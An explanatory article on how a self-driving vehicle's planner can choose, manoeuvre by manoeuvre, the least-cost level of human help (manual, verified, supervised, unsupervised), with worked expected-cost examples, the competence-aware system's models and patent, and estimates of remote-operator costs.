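# Choosing the cheapest acceptable level of autonomy for a self-driving vehicle

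## Who helps a self-driving vehicle, and why asking has a price

A self-driving vehicle is a road vehicle whose software can steer, brake and accelerate without a driver. Most such vehicles still need human help at times. When the software handles a situation badly, somebody has to approve its plan, watch over it or take the wheel. How much of this help to use must be decided at every manoeuvre, and researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, working with Nissan, have treated that decision as a problem of cost. Human help takes time, while driving alone carries some risk of a crash. A planner, the part of the software that selects manoeuvres, can assign a cost to both the time and the risk, then look for the option with the lowest cost among those it is allowed to use.

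The running example in *Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2022) is a vehicle behind a parked truck on a road with a single lane in its direction. The vehicle can only pass by using the oncoming lane, and from behind the truck it cannot detect whether anything is coming. It has three possible actions. It can stop, which lets oncoming traffic go by and gives the truck time to move off. It can edge out to get a better view, which the authors assume carries no risk of a crash. Or it can go, and start to pass.

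### Four levels of autonomy

For each action it chooses, the vehicle also needs a level of autonomy, meaning how far it may act without a person during that one manoeuvre. Basich and colleagues use four levels.

Under manual control ("no autonomy"), a person drives. At the truck, the driver looks for a gap in the oncoming traffic and steers through it.

Under verified autonomy, the vehicle plans a manoeuvre and then waits for permission. A person answers yes or no, by voice or with a button on a touchscreen. The vehicle carries out the manoeuvre itself if the answer is yes, but stays where it is and plans something else if the answer is no.

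Under supervised autonomy, the vehicle pulls out without waiting, as soon as it determines that it can, while a person watches, ready to override it by braking, accelerating or steering. *Introspective Competence Modeling for AV Decision Making*, a patent application by Basich, Wray and colleagues (2021), gives the example of a test drive in which the car drives itself and a human inside can take control if something dangerous develops.

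Under unsupervised autonomy, the vehicle passes the truck with nobody approving or watching. A passenger may be able to grab the wheel, but the vehicle does not rely on that.

The two middle levels are easy to confuse, but they differ in how long the vehicle waits and how much attention the person must give. With verified autonomy, the vehicle waits behind the truck until the person answers, but it needs the person only briefly, before it moves. With supervised autonomy, the vehicle doesn't wait, but the person has to watch the whole manoeuvre and catch any mistake while the vehicle is already in the oncoming lane.

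The level of autonomy is set for each manoeuvre rather than for the whole trip, so a vehicle can use several levels on one trip. It might edge out unsupervised and then ask for approval before it goes. Basich and colleagues (2022) imagine a car that at first needs approval for every move it makes without visibility, and later learns to edge out alone because the person in the car accepts that much risk. Some levels may be ruled out altogether. For instance, the law may forbid autonomous driving in a school zone, and it may be unethical to hand control to a drowsy driver. Basich and colleagues record such limits in an autonomy profile, which lists the levels the vehicle may use for each situation and action.

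### How these differ from the SAE levels

"Level" has a better-known meaning in driving automation. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard usually cited as J3016, sorts driving features into six levels, from Level 0 (no driving automation) to Level 5 (full driving automation). Adaptive cruise control, which holds a speed and a distance to the car ahead, is Level 1. A driverless taxi service that operates within a mapped city district is Level 4.

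A feature's SAE level depends on the roles its designers gave the user and the system, not on how they actually behave. A driver who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control still has the role of driver, and is neglecting it. The level can change during a trip as one feature turns off and another turns on, but no planner chooses a new level for each obstacle.

So a Level 4 robotaxi that waits for a person's approval to pass the truck remains at Level 4 while it waits, because its software still does all the driving. On the four-level scale above, however, it has moved from unsupervised to verified autonomy. Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020) write in *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* that the SAE standard inspired their levels. Supervised autonomy requires roughly the same of a person as a Level 2 feature requires of a driver, but verified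 autonomy has no SAE counterpart.

### Help from a distance

A robotaxi has nobody in the driver's seat, so it gets help over a network. SAE International's standard *J3016* (2021) distinguishes two kinds of remote help. In one, called remote assistance, a remote person gives information or advice to a driverless vehicle in a situation it cannot manage, while the vehicle's software keeps driving. The standard gives two examples. In the first, a vehicle encounters unannounced road works, and the assistant supplies a new path around them. In the second, a vehicle stops for an object that looks too large to drive over, and the assistant sees from the camera images that it is an empty bag and tells the vehicle to proceed.

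In remote driving, a distant person steers, brakes and accelerates in real time. Many people call this teleoperation, but SAE International avoids the word because the literature uses it inconsistently. For example, the "tele-operator" in the Nissan patent application may either plot a path for the vehicle or control it remotely.

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, summarises seven companies' 2026 answers to a Senate inquiry. Nearly all of the companies said that their staff assist vehicles remotely but do not drive them. Tesla said that its operators can also drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour.

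Remote assistance does not fit neatly into the four levels. An assistant who clears a vehicle to drive over a bag is doing something close to verified autonomy, while one who draws a new path is contributing part of the plan. Arrangements also differ in who makes the final decision. Basich and colleagues (2020) assume that the human is always the authority. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company's remote staff answer requests that the vehicle initiates, and the driving system can use or reject their advice. The penalty a planner assigns to asking a person should reflect which arrangement applies, because an assistant whom the software can overrule is a different kind of check from one whose refusal keeps the vehicle where it is.

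If help does not come, the vehicle needs a way to stop. SAE International defines the minimal risk condition as a stable, stopped state to which a user or the driving system brings the vehicle to reduce the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. The vehicle may leave the traffic lanes first or stop in its own lane. Several of the companies told the Senate office that their vehicles enter this state, typically by pulling over, when they cannot reach remote staff in time.

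Stopping as a minimal risk maneuver still carries some risk. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem et al., 2026) describes an earlier simulation in which a remotely driven car lost its connection on an urban road and braked in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. The researchers varied the braking force and the following driver's reaction time and concluded that, on their assumptions, this fallback could count as unsafe. The paper adds that losing the connection in the middle of a construction site might lead to a collision with workers. A planner should therefore compare stopping with the other options, because treating it as the safe default will underestimate its risk.

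### What asking costs, and expected cost

According to the patent application, a tele-operator may take a relatively long time to respond, the vehicle may obstruct traffic while it waits, and the fleet operator has to employ more people as vehicles send more requests. In the 2022 article, Basich and colleagues add that the helper cannot do anything else in the meantime and may find the work tiring. They note that the burden on the helper depends on the kind of help as well as its duration. For example, supervising a car through a left turn takes a different effort from making the turn by hand.

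The planner has to weigh the burden of asking for help against the risk of acting alone, and the balance depends on the conditions. On a motorway in clear weather, a watching human adds little. At a large intersection with pedestrians and poor visibility, the same human may prevent a crash. Asking is also less disruptive when a supervisor is already paying attention than when the vehicle has to call somebody away from other work. This is one reason Basich and colleagues let costs depend on the level the vehicle used a moment earlier. A vehicle that switched levels at every step would wear out the person it kept calling back. No single level has the lowest cost in all of these conditions, so the planner has to compare them each time.

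The tool for doing so is expected cost: multiply the cost of each possible outcome by its probability, and add up the results.

$$\text{expected cost} = p_1 c_1 + p_2 c_2 + \dots + p_n c_n$$

Take the object in the lane from the SAE example, with invented prices. If it is an empty bag, driving over it costs nothing. If it is solid, the damage comes to 2,000 dollars. Suppose the vehicle's sensors leave a 2 per cent chance that it is solid. Driving on alone then has an expected cost of

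$$0.02 \times 2{,}000 = 40 \text{ dollars.}$$

Asking a remote assistant costs 3 dollars in staff time and delay, whatever the answer. Suppose also that the assistant recognises nine solid objects out of ten, that steering round them is free, and that the assistant never mistakes a bag for something solid. A tenth of the original 2 per cent slips through. This 0.2 per cent is the residual risk, the probability of a crash that remains after the human check, and asking has an expected cost of

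$$3 + 0.002 \times 2{,}000 = 7 \text{ dollars.}$$

Asking is much cheaper than driving on alone. If the light improves and the chance of a solid object falls to 0.1 per cent, the expected cost is 2 dollars for driving on alone and 3.20 dollars for asking, so the vehicle should drive on. At these prices, asking is cheaper only when the chance of a solid object is above 1 in 600.

In the second case, the vehicle saves 1.20 dollars by not asking, but its collision risk rises tenfold, from 0.01 to 0.1 per cent. That may be sensible if the harm is a dented bumper, but the calculation works the same way for any harm given a dollar value. A 2 per cent chance of losing 2,000 dollars and a 1 in 50,000 chance of losing 2 million dollars both count as an expected loss of 40 dollars. The calculation sets no limit on the risk itself, so anyone who wants one has to add it separately.

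### Where the idea came from

Since at least the late 1990s, researchers have studied adjustable autonomy, the ability of a robot or software agent to change how independently it acts while it carries out a plan. In *Building Strong Semi-Autonomous Systems*, Zilberstein (2015) mentions two measures from this research of the burden on people. "Neglect time" is how long a request for help can go unanswered before performance drops below a threshold, and "bother cost" is how often or for how long a system asks for help. He found that the research lacked a planner that kept the burden low over a whole task and also allowed for the time and conditions that a handover needs.

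Zilberstein, a computer scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, called systems semi-autonomous if they can work alone under some conditions but may need a person to reach their goals. He distinguished them by whether their planning accounts for human help. The Curiosity rover on Mars is of the first type. It enters a safe mode when it detects certain irregularities and waits for engineers on Earth, but its planning does not include the engineers. A system of the second type plans for human help, including the chance that the help comes late or is mistaken. Zilberstein called such a system strong if it always stays in a state from which it can still reach its goal, with human help if necessary. He proposed that the planner should ensure this first and reduce cost second.

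The competence-aware system, which grew out of this programme, is a planner that chooses an action and a level of autonomy together, using a model learned from experience of how people are likely to respond. Nissan North America, Renault and the University of Massachusetts applied for a patent on it in October 2019, with Zilberstein among the inventors, and the patent office published the application in May 2021. Basich and colleagues write in the application that the vehicle can come to perform at "the least-cost level of autonomy" in any situation it encounters. The first research paper on the system appeared at a conference in May 2020. Basich and colleagues claimed there that, unlike earlier adjustable autonomy, their system distinguishes several forms of human feedback, such as approval and override, and learns to predict them.

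Zilberstein had ranked keeping a safe state above cost. The simplest version of the new model instead adds the cost of driving, the cost of operating at a given level and the cost to the human into one weighted total, so the autonomy profile now has to provide the protection that the ranking used to provide. *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (2020), a follow-up from the same group, has the planner minimise cost without ever selecting a level the profile rules out. The inventors wrote in the patent application that a system with no such limits at the start, free to choose any level, would be "inherently less safe".

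## How the least-cost level is calculated

For a single decision, the calculation comes down to one comparison. Help is worth its price when the expected loss it prevents is larger than that price. Let $p$ be the probability of a collision if the vehicle acts alone, $r$ the residual risk after a person has helped, $D$ the cost of a collision and $h$ the price of help. The vehicle should ask when

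$$(p - r)\,D > h.$$

In the earlier example of the object in the lane, help would cost 3 dollars and reduce the expected loss by 36 dollars, so the vehicle requested it.

### The reject option

This rule comes from pattern recognition, where a machine sorts inputs, such as handwritten digits, into classes. A machine that has to answer every time makes many mistakes on unclear inputs. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for a machine that may decline to answer, and worked out how its error rate and rejection rate depend on each other.

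According to *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, Chow also proposed the version of the problem that uses costs. Wrong answers and rejections each have a cost, and the machine should reject an input whenever the expected loss from answering exceeds the cost of rejecting. If a misread digit costs 10 dollars and a clerk's second look costs 50 cents, the machine should reject every digit that it has more than a 5 per cent chance of misreading. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2021) explains that researchers normally set the cost of rejecting below the cost of an error, since otherwise the machine would gain nothing by rejecting an input. *Learning with Rejection* gives an extra medical test and the transfer of a caller to a customer representative as examples of this cost.

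Chow's rule is the comparison above with $r = 0$. It assigns the same penalty to every rejection and ignores how well the person then handles the case. Later work on "learning to defer" compares the machine's expected error on each case with that of the particular person who would take over, so the machine may keep a hard case if the person would do no better. A self-driving vehicle needs this extension because the people who help it also make mistakes, and different kinds of help remove different amounts of risk.

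### The parked truck with prices

This example returns to the vehicle behind the parked truck, using illustrative costs and probabilities. A collision costs 50,000 dollars, and the vehicle has a 1 in 10,000 chance of one if it passes the truck alone. Verification costs 2 dollars and prevents 90 per cent of collisions. Supervision also costs 2 dollars but prevents only 80 per cent, because the supervisor has to react while the vehicle is in the oncoming lane. Manual control costs 4 dollars and reduces the chance of a collision to 1 in 100,000.

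| Level | Price of help (dollars) | Residual risk | Expected collision cost (dollars) | Total (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupervised | 0.00 | 10 in 100,000 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Verified | 2.00 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.50 | 2.50 |
| Supervised | 2.00 | 2 in 100,000 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| Manual | 4.00 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.50 | 4.50 |

Verified autonomy has the lowest total. Manual control is just as safe at these figures but takes more of the person's time.

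The answer depends on $p$. Passing alone costs $50{,}000\,p$ dollars, while passing with approval costs 2 dollars plus a tenth of that amount. The two are equal when

$$50{,}000\,p = 2 + 5{,}000\,p, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{2}{45{,}000} \approx 4.4 \text{ in } 100{,}000.$$

Below this value, the vehicle should pass unsupervised. Above it, verified autonomy is cheapest until $p$ reaches 50 in 100,000, where manual control becomes cheapest, assuming the human driver's own risk stays the same. Supervised autonomy is never the cheapest level at these prices, because it costs as much as verification and prevents fewer collisions. But if a slow helper raised the price of verification above 2.50 dollars, supervision would become the cheapest level for the original $p$ of 1 in 10,000.

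As with the object in the lane, the residual risk rises tenfold at the point where the vehicle stops requesting human input, here from about 0.44 to about 4.4 in 100,000. A slight improvement in the vehicle's driving can therefore make the chosen manoeuvre riskier.

### From one decision to a sequence

The table leaves out what happens if the person refuses permission. The vehicle is still behind the truck and has to do something else, which also costs money. Waiting is another option, and its cost depends on how long the truck stays.

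Basich and colleagues (2022) therefore model driving as a stochastic shortest path problem. This is a standard way to describe a series of decisions with uncertain results, in which the planner looks for the cheapest way, on average, to get from a starting point to a goal. It has six parts:

- a set of states $S$, each a description of the vehicle's situation;
- a set of actions $A$;
- a transition function $T(s,a,s')$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$;
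- a cost function $C(s,a)$, the cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$;
- a starting state $s_0$;
- a set of goal states $G$.

In the simulation of the truck, a state records how far the vehicle has moved, where the oncoming vehicle is (if this is known) and whether the oncoming driver has given way. "Go" moves the vehicle forward one position, and the vehicle crashes if the oncoming vehicle is in the same position. "Edge" reveals the oncoming lane if the vehicle cannot yet see it, and otherwise moves the vehicle forward half the time. The vehicle can also stay where it is while the traffic changes. Every action costs one unit, and a crash costs far more.

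A solution is a policy, written $\pi$, which assigns an action to every state. The value of a policy is its expected total cost from a given state to the goal:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = C(s,\pi(s)) + \sum_{s'} T(s,\pi(s),s')\,V^{\pi}(s').$$

The expected cost from the current state is the cost of the next action plus the average cost of everything that may follow it. The best policy is the one with the lowest expected cost.

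The equation can price waiting behind the truck. Suppose that each quarter of a minute of delay costs 25 cents, and that the truck has a 20 per cent chance of leaving in that time. If driving on afterwards costs nothing extra, the expected cost of waiting is

$$V = 0.25 + 0.8\,V, \qquad \text{so} \qquad V = 1.25 \text{ dollars.}$$

This is half the cost of passing with approval. If the chance of the truck leaving is only 5 per cent, waiting costs 5 dollars, and the vehicle should ask to pass. A planner has to choose the action and the level together, because if it chose "go" first and then the best level, it would miss the cheaper option in the first case.

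### The three models behind the planner

The competence-aware system makes this joint choice by combining three models. The domain model is the stochastic shortest path problem just described, and it covers the road and the vehicle's own driving.

The autonomy model contains the set of levels $L$, the autonomy profile $\kappa$ and a function $\mu$ for the cost of operating at a level. As an example of this cost, Basich and colleagues describe a vehicle that waits for a remote operator to become available. They add that a machine with limited energy might use more of it at levels that need more detailed sensing.

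The feedback model describes how the person may respond, which here means approval, disapproval, override or no feedback. The feedback profile $\lambda$ gives the probability of each response, and $\rho$ gives the cost to the person. The function $\tau$ gives the probable results when the person takes control, which may differ from what the vehicle intended. In the patent application, Basich and colleagues describe a vehicle that is about to turn left when a person overrides it. The person may complete the turn or drive straight on, and the planner needs a probability for each. The system usually has to estimate $\lambda$ and $\tau$ from experience.

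The planner then attaches a level to every state and every action. An extended action $\bar a = (a, l)$ is a manoeuvre and the level at which the vehicle performs it. With three manoeuvres and four levels, the vehicle behind the truck has up to twelve options. An extended state $\bar s$ is a road situation and the level the vehicle used last. The state includes the last level because switching levels has a cost and because the last level affects how the person is likely to respond. Basich and colleagues expect a person who is already supervising to override the vehicle less often than someone it takes by surprise.

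### What can happen at each level

The transition function of the combined model gives the probability of each next state at each level. In the 2020 version, which Basich and colleagues used in their first paper and again in *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy*, it has four cases:

$$
\bar T(\bar s,\bar a,\bar s') =
\begin{cases}
\tau(s,a,s') & \text{manual}\\
\lambda(\text{approve})\,T(s,a,s') + \lambda(\text{disapprove})\,[s'=s] & \text{verified}\\
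\lambda(\text{none})\,T(s,a,s') + \lambda(\text{override})\,\tau(s,a,s') & \text{supervised}\\
T(s,a,s') & \text{unsupervised}
\end{cases}
$$

Under manual control, the results are those of human driving. Under verified autonomy, the vehicle's usual results follow if its action is approved, and disapproval leaves its state unchanged. The bracket $[s'=s]$ represents disapproval's effect by equalling 1 if the state has not changed and 0 otherwise. Under supervised autonomy, the vehicle's usual results follow unless someone overrides it, in which case the results are those of human driving. Under unsupervised autonomy, the results depend only on the vehicle's own driving.

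The disapproval term can make verification expensive. Suppose the vehicle asks again after every refusal, each request costs 2 dollars, and the person approves with probability $q$. Suppose also that an approved pass carries the expected collision cost of 50 cents from the table. The total is then

$$V = 2 + 0.5\,q + (1-q)\,V, \qquad \text{so} \qquad V = \frac{2}{q} + 0.5 \text{ dollars.}$$

If the person approves almost every request, the cost is close to the 2.50 dollars in the table. At an approval rate of 80 per cent it is 3 dollars, the same as supervision, and at 50 per cent it is 4.50 dollars, the same as manual control. If the person never approves, the vehicle never gets past the truck and the cost grows without limit. Basich and colleagues prove that a system whose only level is verified autonomy can get stuck like this. To prevent it, they include a level like manual control, at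 which the task can always be completed, even if the cost is high.

What happens after a refusal also depends on the design. In one passage of the patent application by Basich and colleagues, the vehicle plans another action, while in another it switches to manual control. The equation fits the first case, since the vehicle stays in the same state and chooses again.

In the 2022 article, Basich and colleagues changed verified autonomy so that a person supervises the vehicle while it carries out an approved action. This is safer but takes more of the person's time. With the truck prices, the extra supervision would cost 2 dollars and could save at most 50 cents, the expected collision cost that remains after approval. They also allowed for overrides in unsupervised autonomy, though they expect these to be rare or absent.

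The supervised case has a less obvious property. Within any one state, the equation makes an override just as likely when the pass would have been safe as when it would have ended in a crash. Suppose the supervisor overrides 5 per cent of passes, and human driving leads to a collision 1 time in 100,000. The collision probability becomes

$$0.95 \times \frac{10}{100{,}000} + 0.05 \times \frac{1}{100{,}000} = \frac{9.55}{100{,}000}.$$

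This is a reduction of less than 5 per cent, whereas the truck table assumed that supervision stops 80 per cent of collisions. To get an 80 per cent reduction from the equation with a single state, the supervisor would have to override about 89 per cent of passes. The verified case has the same problem. If the vehicle stays in the same state and keeps asking until the person approves, the requests do not reduce its collision probability.

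The solution is to divide the situation into more states. If "halfway out with an oncoming car close by" is its own state, the planner can assign it a high probability of both a crash and an override. Supervision then prevents many crashes even though overrides are rare overall. The truck simulation can do this because it models the pass in short steps. However, the planner cannot count the benefit of a person noticing something that its states leave out. Basich and colleagues designed the system for problems in which the vehicle always knows what state it is in, and they leave problems with hidden information to future work. This is a significant restriction for passing the truck, which is difficult because the vehicle cannot see the oncoming lane.

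### Adding up the costs

With these models in place, Basich and colleagues can write the weighted total of driving, operating and human costs as a formula:

$$\bar C(\bar s,\bar a) = w_1\,C(s,a) + w_2\,\mu(\bar s,\bar a) + w_3\,\rho(\bar s,\bar a).$$

The patent application sets every weight to 1, so the total is a plain sum. The costs need a common unit, and Basich and colleagues suggest time. They estimate that help from a remote operator might take 60 seconds, while unsupervised driving causes no delay. The harm from a crash would then also have to be converted to time. If a minute is worth $2, a $50,000 collision equals 25,000 minutes of delay, or about 17 days.

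The weights can change the chosen level even when the road and the vehicle stay the same. Suppose the 2 dollars for verification are made up of 1.20 dollars for the vehicle's delay and 80 cents for the helper's effort, and the prices of supervision and manual control are entirely for human effort. With all the weights at 1, verified autonomy costs 2.50 dollars, as before. If the fleet operator raises the weight on human effort above about 4.1, verified autonomy costs more than 5 dollars, so passing unsupervised becomes the cheapest choice and the collision probability of the chosen manoeuvre rises tenfold. Setting the weights is therefore a safety decision, even if the aim is only to reduce the staff's workload.

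In one simulation by Basich and colleagues, a vehicle planned routes on a map based on Amherst, Massachusetts. A turn at an intersection cost 10 units. The cost to the person was another 10 for manual control, 2 for verified autonomy, 1 for supervised autonomy and nothing for unsupervised autonomy. A refusal added 3 units and an override added 10. A manual turn therefore costs 20 units, and a supervised turn costs 11 plus 10 times the probability of an override. Supervision costs less if the person overrides fewer than 90 per cent of turns.

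In this simulation, an unsupervised turn cost 10 units, less than a turn at any other level. The vehicle could not choose it from the start because the autonomy profile initially excluded unsupervised driving at intersections. Turns always succeeded, so their cost included nothing for collisions. The simulation can therefore show how a planner saves human effort, but not how well it weighs that effort against the risk of a crash. The truck simulation did include a cost for crashing.

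### Competence as the cheapest level

With costs and probabilities in place, Basich and colleagues can define competence. For an action $a$ in state $\bar s$, it is

$$\chi(\bar s,a) = \operatorname*{argmin}_{l \in L}\; q^{*}(\bar s,(a,l);\lambda^{H}).$$

Here $\lambda^{H}$ is the person's true pattern of feedback, not the system's estimate of it. $q^{*}$ is the expected total cost if the vehicle takes action $a$ at level $l$ now and then follows the best policy until it reaches the goal. "Argmin" means the level at which that cost is lowest. Competence is therefore the level a planner would choose for the action if it knew exactly how the person would respond. The minimum is taken over all levels, but the planner may use only those in its autonomy profile, so the vehicle's competence can be a level it does not yet have permission to use.

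Basich and colleagues use the word "competence" in an unusual way, because their definition covers the human and the machine together. A vehicle's competence can therefore change even when its driving has not. It may be lower with a person who underestimates the vehicle than with one who knows its abilities well. Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, instead treat competency as something that an autonomous system can assess about its own decisions, and they call the result machine self-confidence.

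The cost of verified autonomy includes repeated requests, so it depends on how often the helper approves them. Suppose one helper approves 95 per cent of requests to pass the truck, and a more cautious helper approves 60 per cent. With the first helper, verified autonomy costs about 2.61 dollars and is the cheapest level. With the second, it costs about 3.83 dollars, so supervision is cheaper at 3 dollars. When the second helper takes over from the first, the vehicle's competence at this manoeuvre therefore changes from verified to supervised. This is a higher level of autonomy, with twice the residual risk in the table, even though the second helper is more cautious.

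Basich and colleagues say they chose this definition partly to avoid setting an arbitrary performance threshold for competence, but it still produces thresholds. The vehicle in the truck example becomes competent to pass unsupervised when its collision probability falls below 4.4 in 100,000. That number follows from the costs assigned to help and to a collision, so anyone who disputes the threshold has to dispute those costs.

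The highest permitted level is not always the cheapest. Basich and colleagues (2020) generally expect it to be, since higher levels usually need less from the person, but they point out that a higher level may lead to so many interventions that a lower one costs less overall. Suppose the vehicle at the truck may use every level except unsupervised autonomy. Supervised autonomy is then the highest permitted level, and it costs 3 dollars per pass before overrides. If a nervous supervisor takes over on a quarter of the passes, and each takeover costs another 4 dollars, the average cost rises to 4 dollars per pass. Verified autonomy still costs 2.50 dollars, so a rule that always picked the highest permitted level would waste an average of 1.50 dollars per pass.

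The least-cost level can be at either extreme of autonomy. In one of their 2020 experiments, Basich and colleagues simulated a delivery robot on a campus. For the delivery they studied, the robot ended up using only manual control and unsupervised autonomy, because approval and supervision were not worth their cost anywhere on the route. Basich and colleagues do not expect this pattern in every setting.

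### Why planning ahead can cost less

Since $q^{*}$ includes all later costs, the level that looks cheapest at one manoeuvre may not be part of the cheapest plan. Suppose the vehicle must pass two parked trucks, one soon after the other. The 2 dollars for supervision consist of 1.50 dollars to get a supervisor's attention and 50 cents to watch one pass. Keeping the supervisor watching between the trucks costs another 20 cents.

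A planner that considers one truck at a time chooses verified autonomy at the first, because it costs 2.50 dollars against 3 dollars for supervision. It makes the same choice at the second truck and spends 5 dollars in all. A planner that looks ahead sees that it only has to call the supervisor once:

$$\underbrace{1.50}_{\text{call}} + \underbrace{2 \times 0.50}_{\text{two passes}} + \underbrace{0.20}_{\text{between}} + \underbrace{2 \times 1.00}_{\text{collision cost}} = 4.70 \text{ dollars.}$$

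Looking ahead finds a cheaper plan, but not necessarily a safer one. Here it saves 30 cents but doubles the probability of a collision over the two passes, from about 2 to about 4 in 100,000, because supervision stops fewer collisions than verification.

In other cases, planning ahead both saves money and reduces risk. Suppose a side street avoids the truck and costs 1.80 dollars in extra driving time, with no appreciable collision risk. This is cheaper than the 2.50 dollars for passing with approval, but the vehicle has to turn off before it reaches the truck. If the vehicle isn't sure the truck is there, it should compare 1.80 dollars with 2.50 dollars multiplied by the probability of meeting the truck, and take the side street when that probability is above 72 per cent.

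The simulated vehicle in Amherst learned to make choices of this kind. Basich and colleagues compared its routes on four fixed trips before and after it had learned where it would need help, and found that it came to avoid areas with many pedestrians, blocked views and single-lane roads, such as the town centre and the university campus. The delivery robot in the 2020 paper could learn to go around a car park when the crosswalks on the direct route had poor visibility. Both machines could lower their costs by changing route, without getting better at the difficult manoeuvre.

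In their patent application, Basich and colleagues describe a system that considers all the available levels of autonomy while it makes a plan. It can therefore ask for help before the vehicle gets stuck, or find a new route so that it doesn't need to ask. They contrast it with a system that makes a plan first and adjusts its level of autonomy while carrying it out.

### What the patent application claims

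The published application has 20 claims, three of them independent. Claim 1 covers a method in which a vehicle detects the state of its surroundings, selects an action, determines a level of autonomy from an autonomy model and a feedback model, and performs the action at that level. Claims 11 and 17 cover the planning calculation, one as a system and the other as a method. In both, the planner solves an extended stochastic shortest path problem to get a policy, which maps states and levels to actions and levels.

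The remaining claims name the four levels, describe how the vehicle behaves at them, and cover limits on the levels allowed in each state and updates to the feedback profile, the autonomy profile and the model of human driving. The claims do not specify how heavily to weigh human help or collisions, or set a maximum collision probability. A company could therefore use the claimed method with almost any trade-off between human effort and risk.

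The patent office granted the patent to Nissan, Renault and the university in April 2022, with Basich and colleagues as inventors. Claims can change during examination, so what the granted patent protects may differ from what the application claimed.

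## What human help costs

In the truck example, approval cost 2 dollars and a human driver cost 4. A fleet operator would have to estimate these costs from wages, equipment and delay, and they would change from hour to hour.

### Wages and the workstation

DGITM's *Automated road transport systems* (2025), a working document from the transport directorate of the French government, compares driverless passenger services with the same services run by drivers. It puts the cost of a driver at 40,000 euros a year, including employer's charges. A remote operator costs 1.25 times as much, because the job requires extra training. The workstation adds 10,000 euros a year and the premises 5,000. DGITM assumes that it takes three people to cover one post throughout the service's hours, so a post costs

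$$3 \times 50{,}000 + 10{,}000 + 5{,}000 = 165{,}000 \text{ euros a year.}$$

If each of the three works 1,600 hours a year, this comes to about 34 euros an hour, or 57 cents a minute. DGITM allows three minutes for a remote intervention, so each one costs about 1.70 euros in operator time.

A service that never closes needs more people. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks in the United States, puts its remote staff on 12-hour shifts, alternating between four days a week and three, according to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026). That averages 42 hours a week, so filling one seat around the clock takes four people, plus cover for illness and holidays. Breaks add to the cost. May Mobility, a driverless shuttle company, wrote in its own letter to Senator Markey that its staff take a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes they work.

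The figure of 1.70 euros also assumes that the operator is never idle. In DGITM's model, a team has at least two operators, because someone has to watch the other vehicles while a colleague deals with one. Two posts cost about 69 euros an hour. If the fleet sends ten requests an hour, each costs about 6.90 euros. If better software reduces that to one request an hour, it costs about 69 euros, because the total bill stays the same.

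Within a single shift, the cost of a request depends on whether another vehicle needs the operator's time, so neither average is the right price for a planner to use at the roadside. The operators are on shift whether or not this vehicle requests help, and a planner that charged 69 euros per request would avoid using operators who had nothing else to do. Over a year, though, more requests do mean more staff.

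### Delay and divided attention

The cost of human help also includes the vehicle's delay. The earlier example valued a minute behind the truck at 1 dollar. If four other cars are stuck behind the vehicle and their drivers value their time at the same rate, each minute costs 5 dollars, but a planner that counts only its own passenger's time will put the cost at 1 dollar.

The delay a request causes depends on when the vehicle sends it. According to Motional's letter to the senator, its robotaxis usually send requests when they are stationary or moving very slowly, so the passenger sits through most of the wait. Waymo's letter describes a system that keeps driving and working on the problem after it sends a request. Advice arrives within seconds on average, and in the vast majority of cases the software has resolved the problem before an agent answers. Such a request may not delay anyone,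 but it can still take up an agent's attention if the agent has started to look at the scene.

Switching between vehicles also takes effort, since the operator has to understand a new scene each time. *Introducing ROADS* (2025) compares ways for one person to guide several automated vehicles through road works, and finds that one operator can handle parallel requests within limits. Those limits depend largely on how long a vehicle can go without attention and how many missed requests the fleet can accept or pass to other operators. The participants were alert and rested, so operators in a real control room would probably perform worse towards the end of a shift.

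The form of the help matters even more. *AURA* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2026) replaced joystick control of pavement robots with short instructions. The operator types a phrase, draws a path on the video image or gives an arrow for speed and direction. The paper reports that this cut the cost of human operation by more than 70 per cent compared with its baselines. Pavement robots are slow and light, so the saving may not carry over to cars.

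### How many vehicles one operator can serve

The results of most published cost models depend mainly on the ratio of vehicles to operators. DGITM calculates the effect of this ratio for a fleet of ten vehicles on a 10-kilometre route, with field operators who drive out to vehicles that nobody can help remotely. If each remote operator and each field operator can handle only one vehicle, a driverless service with passenger cars costs 172 per cent more than one with drivers. At four vehicles each, it costs 2 per cent less, and at ten, 37 per cent less.

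Biletska, Beckmann and Zadek (2023), in *Tasks of an Operations Control Center for Automated Buses*, did the same for small buses that run 16 hours a day, using costs from German pilot projects. At the prices of the time, a driverless bus with its own remote operator cost 72 per cent more over five years than a diesel bus, and it still cost more when each operator handled ten buses. With cheaper, mass-produced buses, driverless and diesel buses cost about the same when each operator handled two.

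Remote driving allows much smaller ratios. *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023) simulates remote drivers who switch to other trucks between trips. With 0.6 remote drivers per truck, the simulated operator needs 40 per cent less labour, but delays when no driver is free offset some of this saving.

| Model | Service | Vehicles per operator | Cost compared with drivers on board |
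|---|---|---|---|
| DGITM | Passenger cars | 1 | 172% more |
| DGITM | Passenger cars | 4 | 2% less |
| DGITM | Passenger cars | 10 | 37% less |
| Biletska and colleagues | Mass-produced buses | 2 | About equal |
| Biletska and colleagues | Mass-produced buses | 3 | 16% less |
| *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation* | Remotely driven trucks | 1.7 | 40% less (labour only) |

In the rows for cars and buses, the ratio is an assumption. Biletska and colleagues acknowledge that hardly anyone knows from practice how many buses one person can supervise. TransportXtra's *How many autonomous vehicles can one person monitor* reports that Coventry University researchers settled on five vehicles as the most an operator could supervise efficiently without being overwhelmed. DGITM cites research that puts the limit of human attention at five to nine.

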